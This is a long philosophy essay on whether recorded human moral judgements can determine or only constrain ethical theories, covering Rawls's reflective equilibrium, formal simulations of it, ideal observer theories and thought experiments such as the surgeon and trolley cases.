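# Whether Recorded Human Moral Judgements Can Determine or Constrain Ethical Theories

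## What it means to test a moral theory against judgements

Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right or wrong, and why. Philosophers in this field propose general theories and test them largely by considering particular cases. If a theory implies that a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and distribute his organs to five others, most philosophers count that against the theory, because almost everyone judges that the surgeon must not do it.

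A *verdict* is a judgement that somebody must, may or must not do a particular act in a particular case. Many verdicts survive as *recorded judgements* in religious and legal texts, court decisions, surveys and datasets. How far such a record can narrow the choice between theories of right and wrong depends on what a theory is for and on which judgements the record includes.

### What a moral theory does

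The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) gives an example. Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. As Malory is leaving, Sam calls to say that the pipes have broken and asks Malory to come immediately. Malory goes to Sam and breaks the promise to Chris. Most people would probably agree that Malory did nothing wrong, but they could still disagree about why. Perhaps a flooded flat is a worse outcome than a postponed shopping trip. Or perhaps Malory had a duty to help in an emergency, and it outweighed the duty to keep a minor promise.

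In *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, the first part of a book on rival moral theories, the philosopher Marius Baumann describes two functions of a moral theory. It yields verdicts, which should accord with our judgements about particular cases, and it explains those verdicts. A theory's *extension* is the full set of verdicts it yields over all possible cases. The extensions of two theories can overlap a good deal even if their explanations have nothing in common.

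Three traditions dominate the textbooks. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best outcome of those available to the agent. Its best-known version, classical utilitarianism, measures outcomes by pleasure or happiness. On this view, if breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of how it will affect people afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism points out that having made the promise does not matter in itself. Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids acts that fail to respect other people as rational beings, and Kantians explain verdicts by appeal to autonomy and to humanity as an end in itself. Contractualism bases morality on agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets out, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis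 for living together. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one by one, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave complaint, whereas a utilitarian adds everybody's gains and losses together.

In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann calls the belief that these traditions disagree both about which acts are right and about what makes them right the "Textbook View". Testing theories against verdicts depends on the disagreement about which acts are right. Some philosophers deny that this disagreement is very deep, and argue that rival theories can be made *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that they give the same verdict in every possible case.

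People's verdicts count against a moral theory when they conflict with the theory's verdicts. Whether people think in the theory's terms is not a good test of it. A consequentialist can hold that an act is right because it has the best outcome, and also that people do more good when they keep their promises without calculating. So evidence that hardly anyone calculates outcomes does not count against consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right.

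### Which judgements go into the record

Some judgements concern real events, as when a court finds that a builder broke a contract, or Chris forgives Malory. The people who make them often know only some of the facts and may have a stake in the result. Philosophers therefore often use hypothetical cases, in which they stipulate the facts and can vary them one at a time. The surgeon is such a case. Few people have faced his choice, yet Jeff McMahan, in *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, reports that virtually all his students, many of them raised in distant parts of the world, condemn the killing, though he admits that this is an anecdote. McMahan calls such responses *intuitions*, meaning judgements that a person does not infer from other beliefs. An intuition can still take time to form, since a complicated case may need careful thought.

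People also make judgements about general principles, for instance that it is wrong to cause suffering without good reason. John Rawls, the political philosopher whose method most moral philosophers now use, thought that we hold considered judgements at every level of generality and should use them all. Henry Sidgwick, in the nineteenth century, trusted intuitions about principles more than intuitions about cases. McMahan takes the opposite view, that nobody is in a position to accept a substantive principle before seeing what it implies in particular cases. He adds that the principles philosophers have offered to explain why killing seems worse than letting die are all less plausible than the verdicts they were meant to explain. The choice matters because anyone who records "always do whatever produces the most good" as a firm datum has already accepted most of consequentialism before considering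 any cases.

Rawls wanted to start from *considered judgements*, the ones people make with confidence when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose. People actually make these judgements, whereas an *idealised judgement* is one a person would make if they were better informed, more impartial or more reflective than they are, so no archive contains any. McMahan mentions slave owners who believed that slavery was acceptable. Their belief is on record, but we can only conjecture what they would have believed with no money at stake, and it is hard to keep our own moral views out of that conjecture.

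### Determining and constraining

A record *determines* a theory if only one theory is compatible with it. It *constrains* the choice if it rules some theories out. The second is a much weaker achievement, and a few ordinary verdicts about promises are enough to show it:

1. You promised to drive a friend to the airport, and she has arranged no other transport. You must drive her, though you would rather sleep.
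2. Malory may leave Chris waiting in order to help Sam with the pipes.
3. A man promises money to a robber who is threatening him. Once he is safe, he need not pay.
4. A neighbour helped you with your harvest this week because you promised to help with his next week. You are about to move abroad and will never need him, or anyone he knows, again. You must still help him.

An outcome-based theory fits all four. A missed flight and a ruined crop are serious harms, a flood is worse than a late shopping trip, and a practice of paying robbers what they extort would benefit only robbers. Liberman's *Consequentialism and Promises* reports an argument of this kind from P. S. Atiyah, who held that the usefulness of satisfying people's expectations explains why we should sometimes break promises and why promises obtained by fraud or coercion do not bind.

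A duty-based theory fits them too. W. D. Ross, writing in the 1930s, held that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, and that any of them can give way to a weightier one. On a theory like his, you owe your friend the lift and your neighbour the work because you promised. Malory's promise gives way to a more urgent duty, and a promise made under threat creates no duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines ethical egoism as the claim that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. Egoism does better on the list than one might expect. It implies that the man should keep his money, and it handles the airport case without much difficulty, since your friend will be furious and people stop trusting those who let them down. David Hume, from whom the harvest bargain comes, thought that this loss of trust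 gave even selfish people a motive to keep their word. But the move abroad, which is not in Hume's version, removes that motive, so egoism implies that you ought to leave your neighbour's crop in the field. If the fourth verdict is correct, egoism is false. The other three verdicts would not have shown this, or not nearly as clearly.

These verdicts therefore constrain ethical theories but do not determine which one is correct. To decide between Ross's theory and consequentialism, we need a case on which they disagree. Ross supplied one, which Liberman recounts. B promises a dying man that he will pass the man's property on to C. C does not know about the promise, and D would make better use of the property. On a utilitarian view, B should give the property to D, but Ross thought that honest people do not see it that way. If he was right, the simplest form of consequentialism, which assesses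 each act by its own results, is ruled out, as egoism was. Ross's theory would survive. Kantian and contractualist theories might too, and perhaps also a version of consequentialism that assesses general rules, rather than single acts, by their results.

Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist whom Liberman discusses, suggests that when breaking a promise would do more good, we confuse whether the act is right with whether a person of good character would do it. He adds that such cases are hard to construct. If breaking the promise would do only a little more good, it is hard to be sure that it would do more good at all, but if it would do a lot more, breaking it starts to look right. Liberman thinks a case can avoid this difficulty. In her example, Alyssa promises a stranger on a delayed plane that she will write a one-star review of the airline, and nobody will ever know or care whether she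 does. It seems to Liberman that Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it, though she grants that intuitions about so trivial a matter may be murky and that committed consequentialists will probably not share hers. I think this is why it is much easier to use promises against egoism than against consequentialism. Testing consequentialism requires a case in which nothing but the promise is at stake, and we are much less confident in our judgements about such cases.

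### How a record can fail to settle the matter

Several theories may fit the same record of judgements equally well. Baumann calls this *underdetermination*, a term from the philosophy of science, where Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that two or more incompatible theories of the world's hidden makeup can fit all the observations scientists have. In ethics this may happen only because the record is short. The four verdicts above do not separate Ross from the consequentialist, but adding the deathbed promise does, if we accept Ross's verdict on it. Baumann is mostly interested in the possibility that two theories give the same verdict in every possible case and differ only in their explanations, so that no further case could help us choose between them. He stresses that this does not depend on judgements being vague or disputed, and could happen even if everyone agreed on every case.

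The judgements may also fit no consistent theory. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common-sense morality "a bit of a mess", and its main example is a pair of cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Most people think that a surgeon must not kill one person to save five, but that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and into one. This is a puzzle but not a contradiction. Verdicts about different cases never contradict each other by themselves, because a "theory" could just list them all, though it would then explain nothing. A contradiction requires either opposite verdicts on the same case, which any record drawn from many people will contain, or a general principle in addition to the verdicts, such as the principle that the two killings do not differ in any way that matters. McMahan suspects that in some areas, such as the ethics of bringing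 new people into existence, our judgements conflict even though none of them is mistaken, and that we could make them coherent only by rejecting something true.

Finally, some of the judgements may be mistaken. Peter Singer once proposed that we disregard all our particular moral intuitions, on the assumption that they probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex or the needs of long-gone societies. Few philosophers go that far, but most accept that prejudice and self-interest have shaped some confident moral beliefs. Filtering out suspect judgements helps only partly because, as Carl Knight notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, someone who is well informed, calm and disinterested can still reach a grossly mistaken verdict and be sure of it.

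Once we admit that moral judgements can be mistaken, a conflict between a theory and a judgement no longer refutes the theory. The egoist can say that everyone is wrong about the harvest, but will have to say the same about a very large number of other confident judgements, and ought to have some reason for it besides egoism. McMahan notes that we accept physical theories over common sense because they explain and predict so much and give us control over nature. No moral theory has had comparable success, he argues, so we are seldom obliged to give up a compelling intuition because a theory conflicts with it. I find this persuasive up to a point, but slave owners may have found their mistaken intuitions compelling too.

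### Why judgements might count at all

Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that we have little choice but to consult moral judgements, even though they can be seriously flawed. Nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification must appeal to human judgement somewhere. Not everyone accepts this. Richard Brandt proposed to define wrong acts as those prohibited by the moral code that fully rational people would tend to support for their society, and he gave intuitions about right and wrong no part in selecting the code. McMahan doubts that the result would be recognisable as morality, since fully rational people might see no reason to distinguish killing from letting die. Even if Knight is right that we cannot do without judgements, that does not show they are reliable, and Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think people's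 initial moral beliefs are credible.

One possible reason to test a moral theory against judgements is that judgements are evidence of moral facts. Ronald Dworkin called this the "natural model", in which the facts are there to discover and our intuitions are clues to them, as observations are clues to the laws of nature. On this view any judgement might be wrong, even one that everybody shares, and a record of judgements is only as reliable as the people who supplied it. Philosophers such as Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have attacked the view on grounds of reliability, arguing that evolution shaped our moral responses in ways that had nothing to do with their truth.

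On another view, judgements are part of what makes moral claims true. McMahan describes a much-disputed comparison with colour. A tomato really is red, but its being red is partly a matter of looking a certain way to people with normal sight in decent light. Similarly, an act's being wrong may be partly a matter of how people with suitable moral sensitivity respond to it. One person could then be mistaken about an act, as a colour-blind person can be about the tomato, but it is much less clear that everyone could be mistaken under the best conditions. On this view, recorded judgements matter only so far as they resemble these idealised responses. Dworkin's own alternative to the natural model, the "constructive model", treats intuitions as materials for building a theory, without requiring us to treat them as observations of anything.

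The most modest view is that moral judgements tell us about the people who make them. A theory that fits a group's judgements describes its moral outlook in the way that a grammar describes how its members speak, a comparison that McMahan traces to Noam Chomsky. Rawls similarly called his own method, *reflective equilibrium*, "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. In this method, one adjusts judgements and principles to each other until they agree. Recorded judgements are most secure as evidence on this view, because whether a theory fits what people have judged is an empirical question. But a theory could describe slave owners' moral outlook perfectly without giving us any reason to share it.

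These views differ on what follows when a record of judgements rules out neither of two theories. If judgements are evidence, one of the theories may well be correct, but we cannot tell which. If judgements help to make moral claims true, there may be no further fact that makes one theory right and the other wrong. If judgements only describe the judges, the two theories are rival accounts of the same people, and a psychologist could try to choose between them by studying how those people reach their verdicts.

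## Rawls's procedure and reflective equilibrium

Rawls (1951) tried to say which judgements should count, and how much they can establish, twenty years before *A Theory of Justice* made reflective equilibrium famous. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide, at least sometimes, between conflicting interests. He compared the task to inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports beliefs. We test a rule of inductive reasoning partly by comparing it with inferences that careful people already make, and Rawls proposed to test principles of justice in much the same way.

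### Competent judges and considered judgements

Rawls first defined the "competent judges" whose judgements he wanted to use. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows both how the world ordinarily works and the facts of the case. She is reasonable, which for Rawls meant that she follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, will reconsider her opinion and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She also has what he called sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. She can imagine what a good means to those who enjoy it, even if she has not enjoyed it herself, and she gives each person's interest the care she would give her own.

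Rawls defined competent judges without reference to what they decide. If he had defined them as those who accept certain principles, he could not have cited their agreement in favour of those principles. He also wanted to exclude ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for a particular race or class. But a judge's sympathy is hard to check without looking at his verdicts. If a calm, well-informed man who owns no slaves approves of slavery, he has presumably failed to imagine being a slave, but our main evidence of that is his approval.

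Competent people can still judge badly if somebody frightens or bribes them, so Rawls placed seven conditions on the judgement itself:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. She does not stand to gain from her decision.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not especially difficult.
4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
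5. She feels certain of her judgement.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
7. She did not reach the judgement by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls required judgements about actual cases because he wanted them to concern problems that people know and have had time to think about. This excludes the surgeon and the runaway trolley, along with most of the examples that philosophers now use. He also required agreement, which excludes disputed cases. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way and the rest do not know, none of their judgements counts. The remaining judgements are settled verdicts about everyday conflicts. They are reliable but not very useful for choosing between rival theories, which mostly disagree about unusual or disputed cases.

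The last condition prevents circular reasoning. If a utilitarian magistrate calculates the consequences before each ruling, his rulings will agree with utilitarianism whether or not it is true. Rawls did allow a judge to use a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises".

### Why a perfect fit creates only a presumption

Rawls next looked for an *explication* of these judgements. This is a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same judgements, case by case, that competent judges had reached without them. An explication is unsatisfactory if its principles contradict or fail to cover even one considered judgement. Rawls also wanted as few principles as possible, since a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing.

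An explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. For Rawls's purposes, it made no difference whether they came from insight into moral facts or from emotions with a social history. It follows that two sets of principles can both be satisfactory explications of the same judgements, in which case we can choose between them only by their simplicity.

Rawls thought that finding an explication would create only a presumption that, if there are reasonable principles for settling moral questions, its principles probably come close to them. He did not claim to know that there are any. Finding an explication is an empirical inquiry into what certain people have judged, so it cannot by itself show that they judged correctly. Rawls did think that the settled convictions of many competent people were a better guide than principles somebody had made up, because individual quirks tend to cancel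 out over many judges and cases. But a bias that nearly all the judges share will not cancel out, and their agreement will make it look like insight.

Rawls therefore set three further tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principle freely, after criticism and open discussion. The principle should also help with questions that still puzzle them, such as the justification of punishment, much as a good scientific theory explains facts it was not designed to explain. Finally, when the principle conflicts with some of their considered judgements, they should be inclined to keep it and revise those judgements. Rawls's example is the rule that we must not condemn people for traits they could not have changed even if they had chosen to. People often do this, but when somebody points out the rule, many decide that their judgement was mistaken. Rawls hoped to find an explanation for the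 error, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, but did not insist on one.

Rawls sketched seven principles of justice and applied them to the Inquisition. The inquisitors argued that heretics increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. One of Rawls's principles forbids denying a person's claim for the sake of another's without evidence that the two seriously conflict. There was no such evidence, so by that principle the persecution was unjust. Another principle condemns the opposite policy of suppressing every belief that lacks evidence, because holding a belief need not affect anyone else. The inquisitors would have rejected the first result, but Rawls required competent judges to respect evidence, so he would probably have left their verdict out of his record.

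### Adjusting from both ends

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls kept the idea of a considered judgement but set fewer conditions for it. The person judging had to be confident, informed and calm, and have nothing to gain, but other judges no longer had to agree. The judgements were those of one person working out what she thinks, and Rawls told his readers that for the purposes of the book only their views and his own counted.

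The larger change is in how Rawls handles conflicts between principles and judgements. In 1951 a principle could overrule a judgement only after the principle had passed the other tests. In 1971 considered judgements are "provisional fixed points", and one revises either the principle or the judgement, whichever seems less secure. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston, 2010) quotes a passage that goes further, which Rawls dropped from the revised edition. In it, Rawls says we may want to change our judgements once we see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit perfectly. For example, a woman might begin to doubt her judgements about punishment after discovering that they all follow from a taste for revenge.

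Here is an example of adjustment. Ruth is sure that she must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, though it will ruin her shoes. She is also sure that she need not send the price of the shoes to a charity that would use it to save a child abroad. She first considers the principle that we must prevent a death whenever we can do so at small cost. It explains why she must wade in but implies that she must also send the money, so she narrows it to saving people who are near us. Then she imagines a child drowning in another country whom she could save by remote control, again for the price of her shoes. She thinks she would have to do it, so distance is not what matters. She then considers whether we must act only when nobody else can. But if a dozen strangers stood around the pond doing nothing, she would still have to wade in.

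Ruth could return to her original principle and give up her judgement about the charity, deciding that she held it only because none of her friends gives much. Or she could keep all four judgements and adopt a more complicated principle, that we must deal with emergencies that confront us, but that a permanent need such as poverty requires only a fair contribution over a lifetime and no particular gift. Either way, her principle and her judgements would agree. The first option gives her a simpler principle, while the second stays closer to what she originally thought.

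Scanlon, whom Eggleston discusses, distinguishes two uses of the method. It can describe a person's conception of morality or help her decide what to believe. If Ruth were trying to describe her existing outlook, it would be odd for her to give up her judgement about the charity, because she would be changing what she was trying to describe. Giving it up makes sense if she is trying to decide what to believe, but then her resulting views are partly a product of the method, and the record of her earlier judgements constrains them less.

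### Bringing in background theories

Equilibrium is *narrow* when a person finds principles that fit most of her initial judgements and changes the few that don't fit. In *wide* reflective equilibrium she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her other relevant beliefs, from psychology and economics to theories of what a person is. Rawls had this version in mind for moral philosophy, and Norman Daniels gave it its standard form, in which a person brings her considered judgements, principles and background theories into agreement.

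Daniels added that the background theories must have some independent support. If Ruth defends her complicated principle by saying that morality cannot be very demanding, but believes this only because she is sure that she need not send the money, she has counted the same judgement twice. Evidence that people feel less for victims they cannot see would not depend on her verdicts about ponds and charities, so it would give her a reason to distrust her judgement about the child abroad. Knight reports Michael DePaul's complaint that the rule is unnecessary, because anyone who invents background beliefs to suit her judgements is not following the method. But people can argue in a circle without realising it, and the rule helps them notice.

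Taken literally, the method requires everyone to consider every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anybody could do this. In practice he compared his theory with a few familiar rivals.

### Does it only tidy up our prejudices?

R. M. Hare, Richard Brandt and Peter Singer all complained that Rawls had given people's opinions an authority they do not deserve. Weissbord collects their objections in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Hare thought that checking a theory against what people actually think was a sound method for anthropology but the wrong way to find out what anyone ought to do. He said Rawls had shaped his theory at every point to fit his own intuitions, so its consequences naturally fitted them too. Readers who shared those intuitions would enjoy "a cosy unanimity" and mistake it for truth. Brandt argued that firm conviction does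 not by itself make a belief any better than fiction, and that making such beliefs coherent may be no more than "a reshuffling of moral prejudices". Singer imagined two societies with quite different considered judgements. Under Rawls's method, if each reached its own equilibrium, each would have a valid theory and neither would be wrong in any sense.

Daniels replied that these charges apply to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium any judgement can be revised, for instance when a person learns where it came from. Defenders give the same reply to psychological evidence that some intuitions are unreliable, which they say the method can use as one more background theory. Another way to challenge the cosy unanimity is to consult more people. Knight describes several proposals for doing this with surveys or interviews. In Baderin's proposal, philosophers use the public's verdicts on particular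 cases but not its theories, because philosophers' own verdicts are seldom independent of the principles they are testing. This revives the last of Rawls's conditions from 1951, but it would not help against a prejudice that the public shares.

Singer objected to the appeal to wide equilibrium, saying that if the method can absorb every criticism, it is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepted this but thought the method still ruled out deciding in advance that one class of judgements is justified on some other basis, or that another class does not count. This rule conflicts with Brandt and Hare, who both wanted to justify moral views without starting from moral judgements. But it does little to narrow the choice between Ross, Kant and Mill, because a utilitarian can follow it, consider her intuition about the surgeon along with everything else, and then give up that intuition.

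Letting people revise their judgements is a defence against the charge of prejudice, but the more freely they revise them, the less the original record constrains theories. If judgements resist revision, the record constrains theories but its errors remain. Catherine Elgin looks for a position in between, in which initial judgements stand unless there is a reason to abandon them. DePaul allows a complete conversion, such as a person might undergo on reading Marx or Nietzsche.

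Eggleston would relax the test in another way, by counting a theory as in harmony with an intuition if the theory either implies the intuition or approves of a person's having it. Utilitarianism, for example, implies that punishing an innocent person could be right if the consequences were good enough, and most people's intuitions strongly oppose this. But a utilitarian may well approve of these intuitions, because people who do not recoil from punishing the innocent are dangerous. The intuitions would then no longer count against utilitarianism. Eggleston accepts that more theories will pass his test than pass Rawls's, and that other considerations are needed to choose among them.

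### The coherent monster

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) asked what the method implies for somebody who starts from an appalling moral belief. A man might believe, with full confidence, that killing people at random is morally required. If he is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain, his belief qualifies as a considered judgement. He may reach equilibrium with the belief intact if his other views fit it, or if he adjusts them until they do. Wide reflection gives him arguments to consider, but he can reject any that conflict with what he is surest of.

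Most defenders of the method reject the obvious remedy of admitting only judgements that the person is justified in holding, because reflection is supposed to determine which moral beliefs are justified. Keeping only confident judgements can even make matters worse. Knight considers a man with far-right views who feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality. If he discards every judgement he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have led him to revise his views.

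Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who follows laboratory procedure and still reaches absurd conclusions. Nobody blames the procedure for that. The comparison is limited because other scientists can confront the creationist with fossils, and it is not clear what we could confront the killer with except judgements he does not share. Yuri Cath suggests that it might not be unreasonable for people with beliefs so different from ours to reach such conclusions. Scanlon denies that equilibrium guarantees justification. We can admit that a man has reflected conscientiously and still deny that his principles are justified, or even that he is justified in accepting them. Scanlon recommends finding where the man's reasoning diverged from ours and asking who made the better decision at that point. That is probably the best anyone can do, but we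 would be using our own judgements to answer the question.

### Does reflection end in one place?

Rawls left open whether even one person would always reach the same equilibrium. In Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, three philosophers built a computer model in which the question has a definite answer. The model contains a small stock of sentences and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Three measures determine how good a combination is:

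- *Account* is high when the theory implies what the agent accepts and nothing else.
- *Systematicity* is high when few principles have many implications.
- *Faithfulness* is high when few of her initial commitments have been lost or reversed.

Each measure gets a weight, and the weights sum to one:

overall score = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

The agent keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the best score. Then she keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the best score. She repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls. An equilibrium is *full* when the agent has reached the highest possible score and her theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.

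One of their examples contains two rival principles, P and Q, and five other sentences, a, b, c, d and e. P implies a, b and c and the denial of d. Q implies c, d and e and the denial of b. An agent starts out accepting all five sentences and neither principle. She can end with P, keeping a, b and c, denying d and having no view about e. Or she can end with Q, keeping c, d and e, denying b and having no view about a. The two results have the same score, and a random choice between equally good steps decides which one she reaches. The only original commitment she keeps in both results is c.

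This example is deliberately symmetrical, and Beisbart and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the method can be stated precisely. They also ran 500 simulations from random starting points, and 95 per cent ended at a highest-scoring state. When they varied the weights instead, 88 per cent did. These figures show that step-by-step adjustment usually finds a best answer, but not that there is only one. On the complaint about prejudice, they point out that whether the method is too conservative depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, which defenders of the method had never specified.

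Later simulations with the same model measured how often the end points differ, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two random starting points. About half of the 26,000 runs reached at least one full equilibrium, and about three quarters of those could reach only one. Agents ended up in different places much more often when they started from different points. Among 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 648, or about a quarter. Reflection did bring the agents closer, raising the share of pairs that were logically compatible from 7 per cent to 31 per cent.

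A further set of simulations tried every possible starting point for thirty sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria, so the procedure does not permit every outcome. Yet for every sentence in every set, some equilibrium contained the sentence and another contained its denial, so shared arguments alone never determined whether to accept it. We cannot infer from these figures how often moral philosophers would agree, because the sentences had no content and real people do not start from every logically possible position. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model and found that the results depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

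In these simulations the agent has all the sentences from the beginning. Philosophers more often meet cases one at a time, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They describe a case by a row of features, each present or absent. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition conflicts with her principle, she can suppress the intuition, change the central case, change the limit or postpone the decision.

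Suppose each case has four yes-or-no features, and a principle covers the central case YYYN and any case that differs from it in at most one feature. The agent meets NYYY, which differs in two, and feels strongly that her principle should cover it. She can change the central case to NYYN or to YYYY. Either change is as small as possible and gives the result she wants, but the two new principles give different results in six of the sixteen possible cases. Two people who have agreed about everything so far may therefore adopt different principles without either making a mistake.

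Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who did not talk to each other. The agents tended to diverge, and could do so even when they began with the same principle, shared the same intuitions and dealt with conflicts in similar ways. All ten reached the same equilibrium only under very restrictive conditions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people should find it harder to agree, because the simulation made things easy for its agents. This is less clear than they suggest, because their agents can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. That rule ensures that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes early choices permanent, and Rawls's method doesn't include it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, discussion has probably helped.

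Scanlon does not think that morality would be relative to the person if reflective equilibrium had several end points. If two equilibria are equally justified, the claim that they are is itself objective. This answers the charge of relativism, but a record of judgements would still not determine a single theory. The difficulty also matters outside philosophy, since *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the method to language models.

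### What we would judge under ideal conditions

Actual people know too little and stop thinking when they are tired, so perhaps the judgements that matter are the ones they would make without these limits. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine every experience vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Rawls's competent judge is less idealised, but she can be a real person whom we can ask for her judgements.

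Brandt objected that ideal observers might differ from one another, as normal human beings do. Two of them could know everything about Ruth and the charity and still disagree about how much one person can be morally required to do. If ideal observers would disagree about an act, they would not all condemn it or all approve of it, so under Firth's definition the act is neither wrong nor right. A defender can answer that most moral disagreement comes from ignorance, self-interest and lack of imagination, and would disappear without them. The defender may be right, but nobody can consult an ideal observer to find out, and the simulated agents reached different views even though they had access to the same arguments.

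In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wish we were and had matured further together. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) treats this as an extension of reflective equilibrium and remarks that neither idea has a very precise definition. Yudkowsky expected that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict, and wanted the AI to act only where they agreed. This is a sensible precaution, but the AI would have very little guidance if those extrapolated wishes agreed about very little. A comment in an online discussion, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the same worry about a single person, whose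 final views might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments, or who might go on changing her mind for ever.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that a person ought to value whatever an idealised version of her would value. She could be idealised in many ways, such as by thinking alone for a thousand years, talking to everyone alive, or becoming so intelligent that her present self would hardly recognise her. These procedures might well lead to different values, and Carlsmith doubts that anything independent of her own attitudes makes one procedure correct. She could choose the procedure she now prefers, but her preferences about procedures may also be vague or conflicting, and idealising those would require another procedure. Carlsmith still thinks it worth asking what we would value if we understood more, but he argues that at some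 point a person may have to decide what to value, because there is no existing answer for her to find.

Defenders of idealisation can accept part of this. They can rely on the conclusions that all reasonable procedures produce, and say that where the procedures differ, there is no fact of the matter or several answers are permissible. A moral realist, who thinks that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can reply instead that if idealised judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. On this view there is still a single correct answer, but judging under ideal conditions does not guarantee that anyone will find it.

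## How imagined cases bear on a theory

Philosophers cannot consult an ideal observer, but they can idealise the case by describing a situation in which the facts are certain and only the moral question is open, and then asking ordinary people about it. In 1951 Rawls admitted only judgements about actual conflicts, but most moral philosophers since then have relied on invented cases.

### Why real cases seldom separate theories

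In 1884 two English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, had been adrift in a lifeboat for nearly three weeks when they killed the cabin boy for food. A ship picked up the survivors a few days later, and an English court convicted the two men of murder. Almost any moral theory can accept this verdict. A consequentialist can say that the sailors had no way of knowing whether they needed to kill anyone. A believer in rights can say that nobody may kill an innocent boy, however many people it saves. Someone else may object only that the sailors chose the weakest person aboard and did not draw lots. We cannot learn from the conviction which of these features made the killing wrong, because the case had all of them at once.

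In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) mentions the two sailors and thinks that if everyone in such a boat were otherwise certain to die, it would seem better to save some than none. But she adds that the certainties philosophers postulate hardly ever exist in real life, and that the sailors were rescued soon after their meal.

A philosopher who invents a case can stipulate what will certainly happen in it. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares such cases to scientific experiments. Philosophers construct them so that one theory implies that an act is permissible and a rival theory implies that it is not. In one such case, a surgeon could kill one patient to save five. In a real hospital, a consequentialist would also condemn the killing, because the operations might fail and frightened people would stay away from doctors. Consequentialism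 and its rivals conflict here only if the case stipulates that the operations will succeed and that the killing will not be discovered or cause panic.

### The logic of a counterexample

If classical utilitarianism is true, the surgeon in the story ought to kill his patient. But it seems he must not. If that judgement is correct, classical utilitarianism is false. The argument is valid, so a utilitarian has to reject one of its premises. She can deny that the killing would produce the most happiness, although the author can usually change the story so that it would. Or she can accept what her theory implies and say, as the egoist did about the harvest, that everyone else is mistaken. We cannot decide by logic alone whether to give up the theory or the judgement.

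It may seem odd that a surgeon who never existed can refute anything. Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), analyses thought experiments as ordinary reasoning about what would be the case if things were different. On his analysis, the argument about the surgeon looks like this:

1. Somebody could be in the surgeon's position.
2. If somebody were, killing the patient would have the best outcome and would be wrong.
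3. So an act can have the best outcome and still be wrong.

The conclusion contradicts consequentialism because consequentialists make a claim about all possible acts. An essay on thought experiments in The Philosophers' Magazine explains why philosophers make such strong claims. A fair coin might land heads every time anyone ever tosses it, but this would be luck and would reveal nothing about the coin. Similarly, if every act with the best outcome had so far been right, that would not show that the outcomes made those acts right.

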